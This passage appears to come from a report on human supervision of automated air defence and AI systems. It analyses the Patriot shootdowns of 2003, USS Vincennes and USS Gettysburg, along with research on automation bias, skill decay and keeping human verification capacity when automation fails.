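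The newest systems differ even more from those researchers have tested. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) notes that the classic effects were found in trained operators doing narrowly defined tasks, whereas generative AI can take over every stage from gathering information to specifying the action. It is unknown whether the effects then persist, grow or change. A commander using AI agents would have military training, but if the agents chose their own sources, the commander's task would still be much broader than those in the older studies.

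Armed forces could collect better evidence from their own logs, which would show how long operators looked at each case and which recommendations they rejected, but they publish little of this evidence. Outside researchers therefore rely heavily on accidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) is based on cases involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defence systems.

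## What has happened when air defence crews had to intervene?

Since the early 1980s, when the US Navy introduced Aegis and the US Army introduced Patriot, air defence crews have supervised software that can fire by itself. Investigators have reconstructed a few of the worst failures in enough detail to show what the machine displayed, what the crew knew and how long they had to act.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

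Patriot's semi-automatic mode, which needs an operator's approval to fire, came from the older Hawk missile. Its automatic mode, which fires unless an operator stops it, came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes this account to one of the contractor's engineers. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and co-wrote the 2005 primer on supervisory control.

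The automatic mode suited Safeguard because in a nuclear war almost anything it detected at that height would have been a warhead, and a wasted interceptor would hardly have mattered. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly fighters, airliners and missiles share the sky. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, so in practice they had to accept all of the automation or none of it. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the mode.

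In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews facing Iraqi Scuds switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles come in too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement. There were stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army came home trusting the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. Over the following years the Army gave the crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

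On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. Patriot units had no general air defence role in that war, but they could fire at such missiles in self-defence.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the crew had about one minute to decide. The jet's descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were broad because they were based on missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The jet also failed to answer the battery's electronic challenge, probably because its transponder had lost power. Some of the battery's communications equipment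 had not arrived, so the crew saw less of the wider air picture than it should have.

The Tornado is the closest real counterpart to the light aircraft in the invented air defence watch. It fitted a profile that was too broad, so nothing marked it as doubtful. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. Waiting would have been the right intervention, but a crew that believes a missile is flying at its radar has a strong reason to fire.

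After that, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the software in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

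Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The new safeguard had turned a routine preparatory order into the order to fire. On the 1978 scale, the director acted as if the system were at level 5, where nothing happens without approval, but it was at level 6.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight. The crew had fired at what the system reported as a ballistic missile, and Hawley doubts that anybody at the consoles knew an F/A-18 was involved.

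### Reliable per track, unreliable per shot

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

The panel's criticism concerned friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With about 60 Patriot units watching the sky, the panel put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare failure could kill somebody.

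Patriot engaged only 11 targets in the war, and two of them were allies. For a crew looking at a proposed launch, the error rate was therefore roughly one in five, though the numbers are too small for a precise rate. If there were two million sightings, the same two shootdowns would be one fatal error per million sightings, which would make the system seem trustworthy. A crew that had learned only that figure would have been badly prepared to judge a proposed launch.

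The panel named three shortfalls. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software, which suits a heavy missile attack but not a situation where many friendly aircraft are flying. The panel also cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

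Sources disagree about how automatic the Patriot engagements of 2003 were. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley's account rules this out for the F/A-18, which leaves the Tornado. If both accounts are right, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved a wrong classification, and the F/A-18 was shot down when the system was set to fire unless a person vetoed it, which the officer in charge did not realise.

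### Crews trained in drills

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, emailed the Army Research Laboratory to ask how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the study that followed.

The Army's own board of inquiry had already criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". Crews practised the steps of an engagement until they could perform them quickly, and success in the drills qualified them to join the watch. Such drills test whether a crew responds correctly to what the screen shows, but when the screen is wrong, the same response can kill an ally. Hawley compares these crews to the software because both are brittle and cope only with situations that somebody foresaw. He calls an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew "a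 de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in.

Hawley's remedy is expertise, which means years of practice on difficult cases and a habit of checking the system in situations where it tends to fail. But *Patriot Wars* also argues that people are very poor at supervisory control, that expecting them to do it reliably is in many respects unreasonable, and that it is no longer clear what "adequately trained" means for this job. If so, better training would help less than the remedy implies. The 2003 shootdowns don't show how much such expertise would help, because the crews had neither the expertise nor the time in the job that Hawley recommends. Hawley had been warning the Army for 11 years, so he is not a neutral judge, but a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team read the 1992 paper and said that it had predicted everything that happened.

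The Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews how to query the system about a classification. But according to Hawley, training was still not much longer by 2017, and soldiers still left the consoles before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

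The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements in a war zone, made the most drastic change. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved the shot. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

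### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Officers and sailors identified the aircraft, and the captain, not the software, ordered the launch.

The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used, seven minutes earlier. According to the Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Intelligence had suggested there might be an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before.

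The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending the kind of transponder reply that airliners give. But sailors in the control room reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis worked correctly and that the crew failed to take in what it showed.

Fogarty's investigation traced some of the mistakes to particular consoles. One sailor reported a military transponder code, probably because the console was still set to monitor the area around the airfield and had picked up a different aircraft. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read it on a smaller display and compare it with earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into showing altitude, and whether it was rising or falling, on the large screens. The investigation also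 concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack probably led people to distort the data unconsciously.

The system on the *Vincennes* recorded the flight correctly but presented the most important fact badly. A clearer display might have corrected the crew's mistake within seconds, so human error and poor design are hard to separate in this case. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development and acquisition contribute to military accidents, covers both the *Vincennes* and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

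The Vincennes captain had more than three times as long to decide as the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nearly 15 times the 15-second veto period in Patriot's automatic mode. Time and accurate data did not prevent the error, because the people who passed the data to the captain had already decided what it meant.

Yet nothing in the case shows that an automatic mode would have spared the airliner. The outcome would have depended on the if-then rules in the crew's doctrine statements. A rule written by people who expected an air attack from Bandar Abbas might well have covered an unidentified aircraft that left that airfield, flew towards the ship and did not answer its radio warnings.

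### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The crew of Vincennes misread sound data, while the people on watch aboard another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, lacked some of the data and did not know what was missing.

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One jet's two crew members ejected before a missile destroyed it. The other missile's motor burned out as the second jet accelerated away, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions redacted, according to Air Force Times.

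The ship's information about nearby aircraft had been getting worse for weeks. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had failed that evening from about six until just after nine. The identification equipment had developed intermittent faults. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The watch had just spent hours defending against real missiles and drones, and believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. It mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

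According to TWZ, the sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was faulty. Suppose, for illustration, that a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and that working equipment gets a reply from 98% of friendly jets and never from a missile. If no reply comes, the chance that the track is friendly falls to about 2%. If a fault means the equipment gets a reply from only half of friendly jets, that chance is 33%, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault would still put it at about 2%.

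The investigators nonetheless concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that the watch failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. Air Force Times reports that at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile, and that a voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." It also reports that the staff's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

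The second missile had followed the first within about a minute, so an order after five minutes was far too late for the second jet. The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped that shot. Command by negation relies on the superior noticing a mistake and speaking up in time, but nobody did so here, despite the warning from the first shot.

Part of the explanation is that the people involved hardly knew one another's habits. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it three days earlier. The ship took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and the air defence briefing for the night did not reach every unit. One staff member told the investigators that earlier joint training had consisted of working down a list, with no chance to retry what went wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's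 *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts the lack of joint training first among the contributing causes, ahead of weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and the summary does not mention the equipment.

The investigators also judged the captain's decision to fire imprudent, given all the information available. They thought the captain had low situation awareness and the control room team could not help restore it. Hawley's objection to the Patriot reprimand could also be made to that judgement, since the investigators knew which tracks were jets.

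The equipment mattered too, but it can't be the whole explanation. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification fault affected Aegis ships "across the board", and more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting over two years. If many ships had the fault and only Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet, the difference may have been the crew's preparation or bad luck. Near misses on the other ships, if there were any, would help to tell which. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives.

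### Two services, two habits

Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things, but the Army and the Navy taught their crews to use them differently. Kahn and colleagues compare them like this:

| | Patriot (US Army) | Aegis (US Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a track is | By hand, or in an automatic identification mode | By hand, or through separate sets of rules that the crew can switch on one at a time |
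| Software finds the threat, a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" doctrine |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |
| Usual practice | Automatic by default, under guidance from 2002 | Human decision preferred |
| Training | Drills, speed and trust in the system | Several qualified sailors work on each track and learn that equipment fails |

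The comparison suggests that how much the operator decides depends at least as much on the organisation's habits as on the machine. The same software can leave a person making the main decisions or only watching. But the machines also differ. Aegis crews can automate one narrow task, such as removing false tracks caused by weather, while Hawley complained that Patriot crews had to accept its automatic mode as a whole. The two systems' work differs too, since a battery defending against ballistic missiles has more reason to default to automatic than a ship watching mixed air traffic.

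Distrusting the machine doesn't always make a crew slower to fire. As evidence of the Navy's scepticism, Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual, which warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. If time is short, though, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule would doubt the equipment and still shoot. Gettysburg fired 33 years later, and the published findings don't connect its error to the manual, but the rule describes that error fairly well.

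Kahn and colleagues published their paper a month before the Gettysburg shootdown. It used Vincennes as its one example of a Navy failure and concluded that neither the Army's nor the Navy's approach is safe from accidents. Gettysburg is a second Navy failure under a practice that favours human decisions. This doesn't show that the Army's approach is better, because nobody outside the services knows how many engagements went right under each approach.

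### The engagements nobody investigates

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the operator's role in air defence, examines Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. In each case a crew shot down an aircraft it should have left alone. Inquiries usually begin after a crash, so they are less likely to cover cases in which an operator stopped a wrong engagement. In those cases the aircraft lands, and its crew may never learn that a missile was almost launched.

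Correct engagements get little more attention. Around the time of the Gettysburg shootdown, the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times by then. Neither account describes how crews and software divided the work in correct engagements. The Defense Science Board's assessment is unusual in covering all nine of Patriot's missile engagements, but even it leaves out the times a crew correctly held fire.

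Without those missing cases, the accidents don't show how well supervision worked. If Patriot wrongly proposed to engage friendly aircraft twice in 2003 and the crews let both engagements go ahead, they caught none of the errors. If it did so 40 times and the crews stopped 38, they caught 95%. Either way, one Tornado and one F/A-18 were shot down, and the public record is consistent with both possibilities.

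For the same reason, the accidents can't show whether requiring human approval is safer than allowing a human veto. A person appears to have approved the shots at the Tornado, the airliner and the Gettysburg jets, while only the F/A-18 over Iraq was shot down by a system that needed no approval. But nobody has published how many engagements took place under each arrangement.

The accidents are better evidence against particular assurances. The Vincennes shootdown shows that a crew with a few minutes and accurate data can still make a fatal mistake. The loss of the F/A-18 over Iraq is a reason to check which existing orders change meaning when a safeguard is added in a hurry.

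The best source for how often crews stop wrong engagements is probably the testing in which Hawley says the errors of 2003 kept recurring. Testers know what every track really is, and they can test many crews on the same raid and count the wrong engagements each one stops. Hawley says the errors happen most often when the script breaks down, but gives no counts.

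## Can supervisors keep skills they no longer practise?

A test that counts how many wrong engagements a crew stops measures the crew's skill only on the day of the test. If the crew then spends a year supervising software and seldom labels a track by hand, it may do worse the next time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how operators lose skills they seldom practise, using examples from process plants and flight decks.

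Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining cases tend to be the hard ones, and the operator no longer gets to practise on the easy ones. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may control the plant like a novice. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

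Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained through years of manual work, and that their successors would lack those skills. The most successful systems, where people rarely step in, may therefore need the most spending on training.

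### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped doing it and were later retested. On average, scores fell by 0.75 standard deviations for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person returning to a cognitive task scored higher than only 13% of the group had just after training. For physical tasks the figure is 23%.

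Accuracy declined about three times as much as speed. An operator who returns to a manual console may therefore work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes, which a drill that measures only speed would miss.

These averages are a poor guide to how often a crew needs a refresher. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results. In the main analysis, half of the results came from gaps of one to seven days, and only 21 of 178 came from gaps of more than 90 days. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers training closer to real jobs, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear link between the loss and the length of the gap.

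The largest recent review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports about skills that involve movement. It estimates that people who stop practising lose half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gain in speed after about 13. Some military reservists train formally only once or twice a year, and after a six-month gap they would have lost nearly half their gain in accuracy. Planners need a figure like this, but DSTO's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, an Australian defence report, found that the way a model represents the gain and loss of skill greatly affects its results.

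Most of these people had stopped doing the task altogether. A supervisor still sees the task every day, which might protect some of the skill.

### Pilots without the computer

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, had kept their hand-flying skills. In a Boeing 747 simulator, the pilots flew some phases of flight on autopilot and others by hand. Only two ever practised with all the flying aids switched off, but the group's hand-flying was mostly intact.

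The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which follows the route and moves from one leg to the next, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment correctly, but they had trouble keeping track of the plan. Seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without an error of this kind.

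The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and introduced three instrument faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong and said so. But when one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had another that worked. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Pilots who had sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airline practice covers only a few familiar faults.

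The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. That fits the idea that skills fade when people stop following what the automation does, but some pilots may just be generally less attentive.

If air defence operators are similar, someone who goes back to a manual console will still know which keys label a track. They would more easily lose the ability to remember which aircraft should be where and to notice a track that does not fit, which are the skills that would have saved the light aircraft in the invented watch.

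### Doctors without the AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres switched the software on for some days and off for others. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations done without the software.

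The drop is large for three months, and something other than lost skill may explain part of it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would happen if those high rates were partly luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

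The results with the AI switched on are another reason for doubt. In those later examinations, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, and none of the changes was significant.

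The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary and end once doctors stop using AI. A military crew whose network fails during an attack is closer to the Polish doctors' situation, because it loses the software while still relying on it routinely and does not have months to recover. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software left doctors less focused and less motivated without it. If so, regular days without the software might fix the problem, but a refresher course in spotting polyps would not.

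This is weak evidence about armed forces. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Military operators also work in crews and under threat, and their software does more than mark a spot on a screen.

### A model of verification capacity

If skills fade when software does the work, an organisation has to decide how much skill to keep. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a model for this decision. Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a particular kind of error without the automated checker that normally helps them.

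The model treats detection as a matter of how much evidence a reviewer has. Evidence comes from three independent sources that add up: a baseline that even an untrained person has, the reviewer's trained skill, and the automated checker. The unit is the square of d′, a standard measure of how well somebody tells errors from sound cases. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound cases, then

share of errors caught = Φ(√total evidence − 1.645),

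where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. Suppose the baseline is 0.25, the reviewer's skill is 0.48 and the checker supplies 16. The total is 16.73, and the team catches 99.3% of errors. When the checker fails, the total drops to 0.73 and the reviewer catches 21.5%.

Skill also changes over time. Some of it disappears in each period, and practice and training add to it, but only from the next period on. The organisation weighs the cost of practice and training against the harm from errors and picks the cheapest combination. The model assumes that it foresees the loss of skill and pays for all the harm itself, so neither complacency nor indifference drives the result. The checker works most of the time but sometimes fails for a while. After a long spell without a failure, organisations with three different checkers end up like this:

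| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training would catch about 13%, so the reviewers with the strongest checker have lost nearly all the skill they gained from training. The better the checker, the fewer errors an extra hour of practice prevents while the checker is working, so an organisation that weighs costs carefully will cut practice. Over a long run that includes periods when the checker fails, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% for the one with the weakest. If the checker's failures come at random, cutting practice is reasonable.

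In war, failures may not come at random. An enemy that can jam a network has good reason to attack while the jamming lasts, so the average miss rate is the wrong measure. Gan and Gan make the same point about an attacker who picks the moment. They contrast minimising expected cost with setting a minimum standard that holds however rare failures are, such as requiring reviewers to be able to catch at least half of the errors whenever the checker goes down. In their example, this standard adds nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest. They don't say that every organisation should adopt such a standard, because whether the extra skill is worth its cost depends on the standard's purpose and strictness.

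An organisation can't meet such a standard by promising to retrain when trouble starts. Suppose a crew loses 10% of its skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To be just good enough in the fourth month, the crew must begin with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needs.

The numbers come from simulation, and Gan and Gan don't present them as measured failure rates. The model leaves out automation bias and loss of situation awareness. It also assumes that people know when the checker has failed, but the watch on USS *Gettysburg* did not know the ship's identification system was faulty. Skill can hold up better than the model predicts if working with the checker teaches people something.

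### Three training problems

Fallback mode is how a crew works when the automation fails, is jammed or is switched off. For operators who once worked by hand, training for this mode means maintaining a skill they already learned, and most of the evidence on skill decay concerns such operators.

Supervising is a separate skill that manual work does not teach. Someone who has labelled tracks by hand for ten years may not know that the drone profile also fits small civil aircraft, or which of two overlapping rules the software will apply. This knowledge goes out of date with each software update, while the look of an airliner on radar changes slowly. Console operators see only the cases from their own watches, so the best teacher may be someone who reads the logs of many watches. Gaube and colleagues separate the job of overseeing single outputs in real time from that of looking for patterns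 over days or weeks, and they insist that an organisation must assign and train people for each.

The two skills overlap, however. Nobody can check every step of software that applies its rules faster and to more data than a person can. Bainbridge concluded that an operator can judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable overall, and people learn what an acceptable decision looks like largely by making such decisions themselves.

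The hardest problem is to train experts who have never done the routine work. Suppose a navy automates track identification this year, and its operators each spend three years at a console. In three years, nobody at the consoles will have identified tracks by hand, although some of their superiors will have. The superiors' experience may hide the loss of skill for another decade, until they retire.

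The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors. With AI, the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. Afterwards, without AI, it was 36.3%, which was no different from the start once the researchers adjusted for the patients. So the doctors seem neither to have gained nor lost skill from using the AI. But some did only a few examinations in the last phase. Each had also done at least 100 before the trial, so the result is weak evidence about somebody who starts with AI on the first day.

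People can acquire some skills without routine work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which simulation with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical education for specific medical skills. It is less certain that exercises can reproduce the range of cases found in routine work. An exercise contains only the cases its writer thought of, and someone writing an air defence exercise might not think to include a call from an airfield about an electrical fault.

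### What the remedies cost

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. In the invented watch, the crew could do this in a quiet hour, since labelling 30 tracks takes half an hour. The software could keep running with its labels hidden and sound an alarm if they differed greatly from the crew's, and the crew could compare the two sets afterwards. The comparison would give the crew the feedback they need to learn and show them where the software tends to go wrong.

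Operators get mostly easy cases in quiet hours, though. At two doubtful tracks an hour, an operator would need 50 hours of manual work to see 100. A simulator could present 100 in under three and a half hours at two minutes each.

The evidence that regular practice helps maintain skills is fairly good but indirect. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. But pilots who fly by hand more often may be better at it for other reasons, such as enjoying it.

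Simulators let trainers plant faults that would be dangerous in real life. According to Bainbridge, only fast reactions need an expensive, realistic simulator, and a simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a system. But trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general ways of investigating a problem as well as the right response to each fault. Casner's results support this, since practising faults did not help pilots with unforeseen ones. For an air defence crew, a trainer might silently disable the identification equipment, leave an old entry in the database or make a civil aircraft match the drone profile, and vary the fault each time so that the crew can't memorise a list. Planting faults in the live system is worse, because operators who know that somebody is making the software fail will stop trusting it.

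Drills without the network test whether a crew can work without shared data. They cost more than a simulator session because ships, aircraft and headquarters have to take part, and a unit cut off for the day can't practise working with the others. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost far more skill when they were tested in a different setting from their training, 2.07 standard deviations against 0.94. The larger figure is based on only four results, but it is a reason to hold these drills at the crew's own consoles. On equipment, Bainbridge considered operators who know a process only through computer displays and then lose the displays in an emergency, and favoured hard-wired instruments for the most important information.

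Rotation sends supervisors to posts where people still do the work by hand. If a unit of 20 operators gives each of them one month a year in such a post, one or two will be away at any time. Rotation works only while manual posts exist, and automation tends to remove them. A service could preserve a few, for example at a training range with real air traffic, but it would need the work done there only as practice.

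Proficiency checks show whether any of this is working. Gan and Gan propose that reviewers regularly judge new cases without the checker, some containing planted errors, and that testers record false alarms as well as misses. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. A test with 100 wrong cases and 100 sound ones, at two minutes each, takes nearly seven hours. It can distinguish a reviewer who catches half the errors from one who catches 90%, but it cannot detect the skill a reviewer loses in one period, so a service would have to pool results across a crew or repeat the test. The checks also cover only the kinds of error that testers plant.

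### What the rules require

Civil regulators already set minimums for recent practice. Under the US rules that Gan and Gan describe, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. All operators take an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

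Some of these rules do not protect the skills that fade fastest. Three landings are little evidence that a pilot can still navigate without the computer. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but in 2016 government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to know how often they did.

Published military requirements are less specific. DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, calls for training that teaches operators and commanders what a system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, and for periodic review of that training. That covers the skill of supervising, but the directive sets no minimum for unaided practice. Public accounts of the Army's changes to Patriot training after 2003, and of the 15 training initiatives the Navy began after the *Gettysburg* shootdown, don't include one either. Individual units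 may have stricter unpublished standards.

Gan and Gan would borrow the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would derive the minimum from the share of errors that people must catch instead of from a number of hours. For a Patriot battery, the standard might require the crew to recognise a given share of friendly aircraft in a simulated raid without the software's classification. Somebody senior would have to choose the share, and publishing a figure of 80% would mean openly accepting that the crew may fail to recognise one friendly aircraft in five.

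### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some manual methods are too slow however well people practise them. One operator working by hand at one minute a track can label only 60 of the 240 tracks in a busy hour. Patriot crews facing Scuds in 1991 also had too little time to intercept them manually. Hours spent practising a manual intercept that nobody could finish in time would be better spent learning when the automatic mode goes wrong.

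Bainbridge accepted this for failures that develop within seconds. Such failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A navy can't always keep its ships in port, but it can fit them with a second, independent system that takes over when the main one fails. Gan and Gan agree that an organisation with such a backup, or one that can safely postpone its decisions, may need little or no human reserve.

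A crew in fallback mode also doesn't have to do the whole job. It could defend only its own ship, keep friendly aircraft out of one sector, or hold fire on everything that isn't heading towards it. An operator who can label only a quarter of the tracks then needs to pick the right quarter, which depends more on judgement than on keyboard speed. Accepting more false alarms also helps. In the model, reviewers whose skills have lapsed catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% if they may wrongly reject 20% of sound cases instead of 5%. The higher rate of wrong rejections suits a planner who can send a doubtful target back for review, but not a ship under missile attack, where each wrongly rejected engagement could let a missile through.

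The operator also uses this judgement when nothing has failed, because the software still refers 16 tracks to them in that busy hour. A service that has to economise could therefore drop practice in data entry and manual launch sequences and keep practice in working out what a track is. The pilots' results seem to support this, since their hand skills survived with little practice. But those pilots had learned to fly by hand thoroughly before they had much automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that the finding may not hold for people whose first training puts less emphasis on hand flying.

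## Who answers for decisions the operator did not make?

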